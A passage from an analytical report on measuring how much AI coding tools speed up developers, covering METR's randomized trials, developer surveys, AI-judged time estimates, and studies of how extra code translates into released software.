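Both later intervals include zero. For the returning developers, the change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving is larger than chance would usually produce, but six of the original group are missing and the conditions had changed. Based on its conversations with participants, METR thinks it likely that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but it considers the trial very weak evidence of how much more.

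The small saving for the new developers is surprising, because their projects were more varied and included smaller and newer ones, where the first trial suggested AI should help most. The result may be due to chance, or the trial may have failed to attract the people and tasks that AI would have helped most.

METR considers that failure the main problem. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept that condition. The pay cut makes the two trials harder to compare, because no one can tell how many refusals were due to better tools and how many to lower pay.

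Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said that doing too much by hand felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Adjusting for developers' forecasts can correct for missing tasks that looked long from the start, but not for those that proved harder than expected without AI. If developers mainly abandoned the latter, the remaining tasks would overstate how fast they work without AI.

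When developers run several agents at once, a trial can overstate or understate the time AI saves, depending on which minutes they record. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and the agent runs for 40 minutes while she does something else. If the task would take 30 minutes by hand, AI appears to save two-thirds of the time if she records ten minutes and to add two-thirds if she records 50. Developers also told METR that the quality of the finished work sometimes differed between the conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote. In those cases, the trial would be comparing the time needed to produce work of different quality.

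### How much the withheld tasks could hide

A simple calculation shows how much the withheld tasks could matter. Suppose developers have work that would take 100 hours by hand, and they withhold tasks that account for 30 of those hours. On the other 70 hours AI saves 4%, the figure for METR's new developers. On the withheld tasks it cuts the time to a fifth. With AI, all the work takes

70 × 0.96 + 30 × 0.2 = 73.2 hours

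The true saving is therefore about 27%, although the trial reports 4%. In terms of speed, the developers work 1.37 times as fast with AI, while the trial suggests 1.04. The result varies with the share of work that they withhold and how much AI helps with it:

| Share of unassisted time withheld | True saving if AI cuts withheld tasks to a half | To a fifth | To a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
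| 30% | 18% | 27% | 30% |
| 50% | 27% | 42% | 47% |

Once AI does the withheld tasks quickly, the share of tasks withheld affects the overall saving more than AI's exact speed on them. If 30% were withheld, the overall saving could not exceed 33%, even if AI did those tasks instantly.

Nobody knows what share of tasks developers withheld. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their work, and everyone had the same amount to do, 10% of the work would have been withheld and the true saving would be about 12%. The assumption that AI cuts the time needed for withheld tasks to a fifth is also uncertain, because it rests on the expectations of developers, who misjudged AI's effect in the first trial.

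TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the tasks that developers did submit and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. AI therefore seems to have helped more where developers expected it to, but by far less than the fivefold speed-up in the example. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying others, because it tended to show a larger difference, so the gap between 12% and 5% may be exaggerated.

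TFD then made a rough correction by assuming that half of the work was missing and that AI's effect on it was near the top of the range in the data. These deliberately generous assumptions gave a time saving of 20%. The saving could be higher still if the missing tasks are unlike any that developers submitted. The developer who avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand described a 90% time saving, well above any of TFD's estimates.

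Even an accurate estimate of the hidden time saving on withheld tasks would probably overstate the value gained, because those tasks are likely to include "Cadillac tasks", which developers do only because AI has made them quick.

### Designs that could replace it

METR lists six ways to continue measuring AI's effect on developers. It names the drawbacks of asking developers directly and of randomising people instead of tasks. The other drawbacks in the table follow from the evidence above.

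| Design | Advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Fewer refusals and withheld tasks | Higher pay per hour, and no information on long projects |
| Records of ordinary work | Large samples, and nobody has to give up AI | No random assignment |
| Questionnaires | Cheap and quick | Developers have to guess how long work would take without AI |
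| The same fixed tasks for everyone | Developers can't withhold tasks | Less realistic work, usually in unfamiliar code |
| Tests of agents working alone | No human participants needed for each new model | No direct measure of how much people gain |
| Randomising developers instead of tasks | Less opportunity to withhold particular tasks | More refusals, and less statistical power |

A research organisation can afford to pay developers more, but the total cost rises quickly. The developers in METR's first trial spent about 490 hours on their tasks, which would cost roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour. Paying for 800 tasks of the same average length would cost about $240,000 at that rate and $80,000 at $50 an hour. Some developers may still refuse any rate METR can afford.

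A trial that randomises developers rather than tasks needs many more people, because differences between fast and slow developers no longer cancel out. If METR had split its first 16 developers into two groups of eight, and they varied as much as Prechelt's programmers, the trial could have reliably detected only a difference of about 70% or more. Giving up AI for all of their tasks is also a bigger demand on developers than giving it up for half.

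Records of ordinary work avoid this demand. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) studies the introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent at Microsoft early that year. But developers were not randomly assigned to use the agents, and the difference between 6% and 26% in the Copilot experiments shows how much the choice of method can matter.

An employer can deal with refusals more easily than METR can. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a trial with 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services company, of whom they expected about 5,000 to attend. The company removed everyone's AI tools without warning, and participants learned only when they logged in whether they would have no AI, a weaker version of Copilot or a stronger one. They then had seven hours for 14 programming tasks in an internal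 application, and hidden tests graded their work. The trial took place in August 2026, and the registration includes no results.

The design combines fixed tasks with random assignment of participants, and it has its own limitations. The researchers removed any task that the strongest model could solve at the first attempt, which excludes some of the work where AI helps most. Unlike a maintainer, participants don't know the code in advance. Employees in jobs such as sales all received AI, and the researchers will assume they would have scored zero without it, so any average that includes them depends on that assumption. In half of the session, participants had to work out the requirements from an interview with a colleague who doesn't program, which is a part of real work that most fixed tasks leave out.

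Researchers can also compare two AI tools, so that nobody has to work without one. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes a study by Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI in which 20 developers used both Copilot and an agent, OpenHands, in random order. Such a study measures only the gain from one tool to the next, but a series of them could track progress over time. If each of three successive upgrades made developers 1.2 times as fast, they would be about 1.7 times as fast with the last tool as with the first. However, any consistent error would multiply in the same way, and each comparison would use the tasks developers were doing at the time.

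## Estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI

Researchers who can't get developers to work without AI can instead collect estimates of how long the work would have taken without it. These can come from the developer who did the work or from an AI model given a record of what she produced. Both methods are cheap and cover far more work than a trial does, but they rely on a guess for the time without AI, which a trial measures.

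### What developers believed and what happened

METR's early-2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that collected both guesses and measurements of AI's effect from the same developers. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result and offered them up to $50 or $100 for accuracy.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | As a speed |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
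| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

Developers believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time, but the researchers measured a 19% slowdown, a gap of 39 percentage points. This gap is better established than the slowdown, which is why METR (2025) considered using the words "Developers Overestimate Speedup" in the title of its main chart. The confidence interval for the slowdown starts at 2%, so AI may have barely slowed developers down, but even then their estimate would have been wrong by 22 points.

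Working with AI for weeks barely changed the developers' minds, possibly because a developer can hardly detect a 19% slowdown from her own work. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, all different. If one of them kept perfect records of eight tasks with AI and eight without, and the standard deviation of her times was half their average, she could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 70%, by the same approximation used to choose a trial's size.

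### Why AI might feel faster than it is

One proposed cause is that people mistake less effort for less time. Evidence from the trial is mixed. One developer told Becker and colleagues that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, but a third noticed no difference.

Experiments on simpler tasks provide better evidence. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,237 American adults short tasks such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Some predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, with or without a chatbot, while a hidden timer ran. AI lowered the effort people reported by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale but did not significantly reduce the average time. Participants who pasted the instructions straight into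 the chatbot reported less effort than those who wrote their own prompts but weren't significantly faster.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three similar studies with 2,691 people in total. Participants predicted their unassisted times well and were badly wrong only about AI:

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
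| With AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Time saved | 56 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

On the easier tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone. Participants predicted almost exactly how little effort the work would take with AI, which fits with them expecting easy work to be quick. But neither paper varied effort independently of other factors, so this link remains a hypothesis. The people who made the predictions had not done the tasks, so their estimates reflect expectations rather than memories.

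One of the three studies tested the effect of experience. It randomly assigned people to complete two tasks with or without AI, then gave them two more. Those who had just used AI were more likely to think it would be faster on the new tasks. Using a chatbot for a few minutes is very different from using AI for weeks on a familiar codebase, but in both cases people used the tool without learning how little time it saved.

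Another suggestion is that people don't count the time they spend waiting. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant thought that he had lost much of his gain from AI in the past to social media while prompts ran, but much less of it during the trial. If a developer remembered a 119-minute task as taking 80, forgetting the waiting would explain only about five of the missing 39 minutes, and forgetting idle time might explain some more. In the first of Yu's papers, the chatbot answered in about three seconds on average and people still underestimated their time with it by almost a minute, so the illusion doesn't depend on long waits.

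Developers may also remember AI's successes better than its failures. They rejected more than half of Cursor's suggestions, so they saw many failures, but nobody tested what they remembered. Selective memory of the trial can't explain why they expected a 24% saving before it began, or why experts who did none of the tasks expected an even larger one. A simpler explanation may be that developers already believed AI would save them time and kept most of that belief.

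### Whether the 2025 error applies to 2026

Correcting developers' current reports by subtracting the 39 points gives a result that depends heavily on how one does the subtraction. Suppose a developer reports in 2026 that AI makes her three times as fast, which means it saves 67% of her time.

| How the 2025 error carries over | Corrected speed |
|---|---|
| Subtract 39 points from the share of time saved | 1.4 |
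| Divide by 1.49, the ratio of believed to measured speed | 2.0 |
| Subtract 0.41, the difference between believed and measured speed | 2.6 |

All three corrections reproduce the 2025 result exactly, and the trial gives no reason to prefer one of them. The trial's uncertainty widens the range further, since the second method gives values from 1.7 to 2.4 across the trial's confidence interval.

The error also comes from 16 people who knew their code extremely well and mostly worked through each task alongside the AI. Someone who misjudges whether AI made a two-hour task 20% longer or shorter may still be right that an agent did a week's work in an afternoon. But people who use agents have often never done the task by hand, so they have less experience to base a guess on.

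Comparing surveys with unrelated experiments doesn't give a better correction. The review *Vibe Coding* finds a gap of roughly 70 percentage points between the highest gains, which come from vendors and self-reports, and the lowest, which come from independent measurement. But METR points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, so some of the gap may reflect real progress in the tools.

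The best evidence about newer tools comes from METR's second trial, for which developers again forecast their times. TFD estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers expected it to save at least an hour. A 12% saving amounts to an hour only if the task takes more than eight hours without AI. Unless the tasks were that long, developers still expected too much in late 2025, although some of the shortfall may have arisen because they abandoned hard tasks when they could not use AI. Developers' reports are therefore probably too high, but an evaluator has no reliable number to subtract from them.

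### METR's survey of technical workers

METR's survey, which ran from February to April 2026, shows how much estimates depend on the question asked. Of the 349 respondents, only 87 were software engineers, while 129 were academics or PhD students, 71 were researchers, and 48 were founders or managers. METR found them through GitHub, university directories, X, and its own staff and their contacts. About 70% received payment, averaging $200. Half regularly used Claude Code, so the sample was not representative of the profession.

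A question about speed asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Because people may do tasks with AI that they would otherwise skip, METR also asked about the value of their work in three ways:

- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's;
- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them;
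- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

The median answer for speed was 3x, and the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Respondents who said they would have needed two months should also have said they would have produced about half the value in one, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers to the two questions. It had also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because people who share a job have to coordinate, but that did not clearly happen. The median for speed is also somewhat sensitive to how strictly METR filters out inconsistent responses. METR removed 10 of the original 359.

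Even consistent answers can be wrong, because a person who mistakenly believes that AI has doubled her output can give that answer to every version of the question. METR therefore looked more closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It was suspicious of two others because what they described did not match its sense of what agents could do. A fifth did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was in speed or quantity rather than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two. METR did not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven, although such extreme cases are a poor guide to the other 342 people.

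METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They know the results of the 2025 trial better than anyone, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. That knowledge may instead have made them too cautious. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or find it harder to switch to tasks where AI helps more.

The survey's median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. AI slowed down the developers in METR's first trial, who had expected it to cut their time by 24%, equivalent to working 1.32 times as fast. The survey's figure for 2025 is close to that expectation, which suggests only that respondents accurately remembered what people like them used to believe.

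A survey of technical workers from early 2025 points to smaller gains at that time. In Rethink Priorities' *LLM industry survey* (2025), half of the respondents used language models for two hours a week or less, and most expected only a modest loss of productivity without them. Someone who uses AI for two hours of a 40-hour week would have to work seven times as fast during those hours to get 1.3 times as much done over the week. METR's respondents probably used AI more than that, so both surveys may be accurate for the people they reached.

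The forecast for 2027 implies that growth will slow, from a 54% rise in the first year to 25% in the second. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would allow their expectations to be compared with their later reports. It recommends that companies wanting to track how AI speeds up their research ask about value instead of speed, and give priority to managers or productivity researchers over the individual employees who use the tools.

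### What people would give up to keep AI

Economists often trust people's spending more than their stated opinions. METR asked its respondents what they would accept to give up their AI tools, and the median answer for one month was equivalent to 29% of salary. If an employee's pay were always proportional to her output and she cared only about pay, she would give up as much as 50% of it to keep AI that doubled her output, because losing the AI would halve her pay. Under the same assumptions, an answer of 29% corresponds to a gain of 1/(1 − 0.29), or 1.4x, which is at the bottom of the range respondents gave for value.

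METR considers this weak evidence. The question was hypothetical, and METR did not know what people earned, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate their salaries from their employer and location. Some answers exceeded a full month's pay. More fundamentally, when an employee's output falls by half for a month, her salary doesn't fall by half, because her employer bears most of the loss. She might name a large sum because she dreads a month of tedious work, or because she wrongly believes AI makes her faster.

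People keep using tools that don't save them time. After METR's first trial, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor. Becker and colleagues doubt that the developers did so only because they misjudged their speed, and think the tool must offer them something of value. When Yu and colleagues let people choose how to do easy tasks, participants used AI 38% of the time, even for sums such as 27 + 56. In the study that assigned people to start with or without AI, those who started with it chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, so habit may partly explain why people keep using it.

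Refusing to work without AI is stronger evidence than an estimate in one respect, because the developers in METR's second trial turned down money. But METR paid them by the hour. One developer, who avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand, could have earned $1,000 for doing each one by hand, compared with $100 with AI. He said that having to do one without AI would be painful. He may have been protecting his output, if his time was worth far more to him than $50 an hour, and he may also have been avoiding tedium that the pay did not make up for. Either way, he refused because of what he expected, before anyone had timed the task. Another developer, whom METR invited back from the first trial, wanted to help with the research but was torn because "I really like using AI!"

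Refusals and payments therefore show that people strongly prefer to work with AI, but not how much more they produce with it. METR suggests taking AI away from some respondents for a month, so that they have a reason to answer carefully. It also suggests asking employers what payment they would accept, since they receive most of the value of any extra output and don't experience the tedium.

### AI models as judges

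An AI model can estimate unassisted time for thousands of tasks without growing tired or attached to a tool. The usual result is a *time savings factor*, the estimated time without AI divided by the time with it. In early 2026, METR calculated it from 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff had done with Claude Code that January:

1. One model, GPT-4o, summarises what the agent did in each session and keeps the changes to the code.
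2. A second model, GPT-5, acts as the judge. It decides which requests succeeded and estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the context would need to produce the same results by hand. Failed requests, abandoned work and the setting up of agents count as zero.
3. To find the time with AI, METR divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts those in which the person typed at least one message. If she was using several agents in one window, it counts once.
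4. METR divides the first time by the second for each person and day.

Suppose a developer types messages in six ten-minute windows while an agent writes the invoice download, and the judge estimates that the code would take four hours by hand. The method counts one hour of her time, so the factor is 4. If she also spends half an hour reading the result without typing, the method doesn't count that time, and the true factor is 2.7. The method can also understate the factor, because one short message counts as ten minutes.

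The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR thinks running agents in parallel may increase the savings considerably, and that its trials may not have measured this because they gave developers one task at a time.

METR checked the judge against 34 estimates by its staff. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and usually higher. The correlation between the two sets was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, which METR compares with 0.67 for human estimates in an earlier test. The higher correlation does not mean that the judge is more accurate than people, because the earlier test compared estimates with recorded working times, not with other estimates.

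Several staff members also estimated their own factor at the end of a day, and all of their estimates were lower than the AI judge's. Replacing self-reports with an AI judge to avoid human optimism may therefore produce a higher estimate.

Epoch AI adapted the method to public code. It examined 7,524 pull requests merged into the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026, and focused on 41 core contributors. It had three models estimate how long each pull request would take by hand and used the middle estimate. It then spread those hours over the days when the contributor made commits.

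Epoch AI had no record of how long the contributors worked, so it looked for days with more than 24 hours of estimated work, which nobody could do unaided. These made up 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 and 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure is only two days out of 101, but the share was also low, at around 1%, in the second half of 2025, when there were many more days to count. A contributor who works for three days and commits everything on the last can appear to have done more than 24 hours of work in one day, but this would help explain the rise only if the habit became more common.

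The three models ranked the pull requests almost identically, but for the typical pull request, the highest time estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the three estimates for a day's work are 12, 20 and 30 hours, that work falls below the 24-hour threshold on the middle estimate and above it on the highest. The rising trend is more reliable than the 8% figure because the same models produced the estimates for every quarter.

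The largest of these studies is Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025), which had Claude assess 100,000 of its own conversations with users. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI reduced the time by 80%, a fivefold speedup.

| | METR | Epoch AI | Tamkin and McCrory |
|---|---|---|---|
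| Record of the work | Sessions with a coding agent | Merged pull requests | Chatbot conversations |
| Time without AI | Estimated by GPT-5 | Middle estimate of three models | Estimated by Claude |
| Time with AI | Ten-minute windows with a typed message | Calendar days | Estimated by Claude |
| Result | Factors of about 1.5 to 13 | 8% of days above 24 hours | Factor of about 5 |

Anthropic's factor is the ratio of two rough estimates, and Claude had no data on what people did after a conversation ended. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude and the user then spends 30 minutes checking the answer, the saving is 47% instead of 80%, and the factor falls from 5 to 1.9. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that this missing time probably makes their estimates too high, and note that trials have usually found smaller savings.

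In a test on 1,000 software tasks with recorded working times, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. This is a respectable result, since Claude saw only each task's title and description. However, a correlation doesn't measure whether the estimates are too high overall. If Claude doubled every estimate, the correlation would stay the same and every time savings factor would double. Claude did tend to overestimate, particularly on short tasks, though it underestimated long ones.

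### Why METR and Epoch AI call their figures upper bounds

Both organisations say the true productivity gain is probably lower than their figures suggest, even if the judges estimate the times correctly. Without AI, engineers would build less or build it differently, so the time needed to reproduce everything they made with AI exaggerates what they gained. One METR employee examined eight pull requests and found that three and a half were work they would not have done without AI. That work accounted for about 47% of the estimated unassisted time. If someone with a factor of 4 had the same mix and the extra work was worthless, the factor would fall to 2.1. The extra work probably had some value, so the gain would lie between 2.1 and 4.

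A session record also leaves out the part of the day that AI doesn't speed up. METR gives the example of a researcher who works four times as fast for four hours with Claude Code and then spends four hours in meetings, which makes the gain over the whole day 2.5x. The judge's estimates also assume a general software engineer, whereas METR's staff specialise and would often finish their usual kind of work sooner.

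METR calls its limit "soft" because a person could gain more from AI in work that the records leave out, such as research with a chatbot, though it doubts this was true of its seven staff. The limits also depend on how accurate the judges are. If the models that Epoch AI used as judges underestimate long tasks, as Claude did in Anthropic's test, then more days than Epoch AI reported contain work that would have taken over 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI didn't compare its judges with human estimates, and it warns that METR's check doesn't apply to them because they saw finished code instead of the sessions that produced it.

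### From one conversation to a whole economy

Tamkin and McCrory then estimated what these savings would mean for American productivity. They matched conversations to tasks in the O\*NET catalogue and multiplied each task's share of national wages by the natural logarithm of its time savings factor. For tasks that make up about 11% of wages and go five times as fast, this gives 0.11 × ln 5, or about 0.18. They assume that everyone adopts the tools within ten years, so productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, roughly doubling its growth rate since 2019. Claude also supplied the number of hours that workers spend on each task.

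METR (2026) objects to applying the fivefold saving to everything an O\*NET entry covers. Suppose a translator used to spend four hours a week on work under one entry, including only 24 minutes on short paragraphs that Claude can translate five times as fast. Her old work would now take 3 hours and 41 minutes, a saving of 8%. But if she now translates many more short paragraphs and fewer long contracts, she may still spend four hours a week on the entry, and every conversation Anthropic sees will show a saving of 80%.

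The total depends heavily on how much of the old work in each entry AI really speeds up:

| Share of old work in each entry that goes five times as fast | Gain across the economy |
|---|---|
| All of it | 18% |
| Half | 6% |
| A tenth | 0.9% |

These figures count only time saved on old tasks, so the gain in value would be somewhat larger. METR doesn't estimate which row is closest to the truth. Conversations with Claude can't be used to determine this, because they contain none of the work that people still do without Claude. Researchers would need to record everything workers do under an entry, with and without AI, and compare it with what they did before.

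## From more code to delivered software

Pass-through is the share of a gain in writing code that reappears as a gain in finished software. If a team writes 30% more code and completes 10% more features, its pass-through is one third.

To calculate it, we need measurements at two points on the path from request to release. Activity data, the automatic records of code changes, reviews and closed work items, can supply both. GitHub dates every commit and pull request, and the issue tracker dates the completion of the invoice download, so neither measurement depends on anyone's memory or guesses.

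The records still need to be compared with work done without AI. In *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026) followed two open-source projects but made no such comparison. In vLLM, a program for running language models, merged pull requests rose from 38 a month in 2023 to an average of 797 a month from January 2025 onwards. But the project also gained about ten contributors a month, which would have raised the count even without AI. Bot accounts submitted fewer than 0.2% of the pull requests, but that figure is little help in judging AI's contribution because developers often submit an agent's work under their own names.

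The measured benefit of AI can vary greatly with the choice of comparison. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites figures from GitClear, a code analysis company. In 2025, daily AI users produced about four times as much as non-users, but only about 12% more than they had produced a year earlier. Osmani reads this as four times the code for a tenth more value. If both figures measure the same kind of output, and non-users' output held steady, the daily users were already producing about 3.6 times as much as non-users the year before. Most of the fourfold gap would then reflect existing differences between the two groups of developers rather than the effect of AI.

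### A vendor's score that doubled

Navigara sells software for measuring engineers' performance. Malina and Bachel (2026) announced in a press release, *Beyond the Hype*, that developer performance at Cloudflare, Vercel, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had risen 116% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. The figure is the rise in Navigara's own score, which the company calculates for every commit merged into the main code of 66 public repositories. Navigara multiplies the structural complexity of each change by a factor that favours targeted edits in complicated parts of the program, then lowers the score for copied code, mechanical edits and the rewriting of very recent work.

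Because the score is the product of several factors, modest increases in each can double it. Suppose an engineer makes 40% more commits, and both their average complexity and the multiplier rise by 25%. Her score rises by 119% (1.4 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 2.19). The score also tracks work only as far as the main codebase, so it would rise by the same amount even if none of her work reached a customer.

Navigara chose three of the six companies because they often make public claims about AI and productivity, and the study had no comparison group. New staff explain little of the rise, since the score rose 98% among 418 engineers who were active throughout. Malina and Bachel disclose their commercial interest and say they make only descriptive and correlational claims, which is much more cautious than their headline.

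### Following work through 718 firms

Chen and Stratton measured both ends of the path. Jellyfish, a company that sells engineering analytics, gave them records of about 300 million work events, covering some 700,000 workers. These included code on GitHub, issues in Jira, calendar meetings, staff records and use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Comparing early adopters with later ones, Chen and Stratton found these changes:

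| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished issues and epics | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant), with gains above 12% ruled out |

Finished work rose by at most 12% with agents, so at most about 40% of the gain in lines of code, or about half of the gain in pull requests, carried through to finished work. These upper limits are rough because the gains in code are uncertain too. If pull requests really rose by only 15%, as much as 80% of that gain could have carried through. The data are also consistent with none of it carrying through.

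The 12% ceiling applies to firms' output, not to output per engineer, and a firm might use faster coding to employ fewer engineers instead of finishing more work. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of engineers, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. In the unlikely case that finished work rose by 12% while the number of engineers fell by 13.8%, output per engineer would be up by 30%, as much as lines of code.

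### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between how much agents increase code and how much they increase delivered software to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. In their model of software production, AI affects both the amount and the quality of the code that reaches reviewers, and either can create a bottleneck.

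Suppose a team writes 40 pull requests a month, each takes an hour to review, and its reviewers have 44 hours. With agents, the team writes 50, but the reviewers can finish only 44, so a 25% gain in pull requests written becomes a 10% gain in pull requests merged. If pull requests written with agents take 66 minutes each to review, the reviewers finish 40 and the gain disappears. At 72 minutes, they finish fewer than 37, so the team merges less than it did without agents. It could recover some of the loss by moving developers from writing to reviewing, but it would give up some of the extra code.

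Review may not be the only cause. In a January 2026 post about an early version of the study, Jellyfish suggested that developers might spend the time they save on testing or cleaning up old code, and that cautious companies use AI to clear bug backlogs rather than to build features customers are waiting for. Either would limit the number of finished features even if reviewers had time to spare.

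### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the same shrinkage among individuals. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used Microsoft's confidential records or public traces, such as an agent's instruction file, to date each developer's first use of an AI tool. At least one of the three disclosed relationships that may be relevant to the research.

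They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time of year one year earlier, because an apparent non-user from the same year might have been using AI undetected. The effects below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation had passed.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
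| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Agents working unattended added a further 34% to commits and 72% to pull requests, but they can't publish a release themselves. The best-known figures from the study, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are sums of effects estimated separately for each generation of tools, on different groups of developers.

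For interactive agents, the percentage gain in releases was 3% as large as the gain in lines of code, 19% as large as the gain in commits and 31% as large as the gain in pull requests. The comparison with lines of code is the least informative because agents tend to write wordier code. For autocomplete, the gain in releases was nearly as large as the gain in pull requests. The newer agents still increased releases by more than autocomplete did.

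The drop may be less steep than the table suggests, because its rows cover different developers. A percentage gain in releases needs a starting figure above zero, so that row includes only developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption, about 12% of the agent users. They were probably more active than average, and more active developers gained less. Commits rose by 62% among the most active quarter, against 217% among the least active. If 62% is the better comparison, a third of the gain in commits reached releases instead of a fifth. But the gains still shrank from stage to stage when Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis within groups of similarly active developers.

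The gain in releases also varied by tool. It was 29% for Claude Code users and close to zero for users of OpenAI's Codex and of GitHub's interactive agent, though Claude Code may have attracted more skilled developers.

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what the previous stage produced and further human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *A* and the effort stays fixed, this stage's output grows by a factor of

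[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how heavily the stage depends on the previous one, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is low when extra code can't make up for missing human work. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3, best fit the autocomplete results. Lines of code grew by a factor of 3.28, so the model predicts that files grow by a factor of [0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3) = 1.54. That is a 54% increase, close to the 51% measured. Repeating the calculation for each later stage gives 9% more releases, compared with 10% measured.

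Under the same formula, an infinite supply of code would raise files by 59% but releases by only 9.5%. Autocomplete had therefore already produced nearly all the gains that help with writing lines could, and the 20% rise in releases with agents must come partly from help at later stages. Demirer and colleagues interpret it the same way, but they call the model highly stylised, and it fits two parameters to only five numbers.

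### More apps, no more use

Software can be released without benefiting anyone. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces and measured how much people used them in their first three months. On Apple's App Store, new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play recovered modestly after a long decline, and there was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

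Total use of each month's new apps did not rise on any of the platforms. During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps are not giving people software that suits them better, but the falling share of apps that find an audience can't establish that alone. The share of iPhone apps that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, so if the number of new apps grew by more than half over the same period, more apps than before found a small audience. The flat totals are better evidence against a large benefit, but Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are poor or users never came across them. The marketplaces also don't cover the software that companies write for themselves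 or sell to other businesses.

### Whether the gains are lost or only hidden

If AI leads teams to take on larger pieces of work, a count of finished pieces will miss some of the gain. Chen and Stratton checked for this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need to resolve each issue, and the average prediction didn't change after adoption. This suggests that issues did not get larger, but the check could miss work that an issue's description doesn't mention, such as thorough tests for the invoice download. Demirer and colleagues found that commits had not become smaller, so developers were not inflating the count by splitting their work into smaller commits. They did not measure the size of releases. A project that publishes a new version on the first of every month would show no gain in releases even if each version contained twice as many features.

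Employees who never use the tools dilute the firm's gains in code and finished work by the same proportion, so they don't explain why finished work rose by less than code. If only half the engineers used agents, a 12% ceiling for the firm would allow a gain of up to 24% among users, but their gain in code would also be twice the firm's average. The developers in the GitHub study had all adopted the tools themselves, and their gains also shrank between code and finished work.

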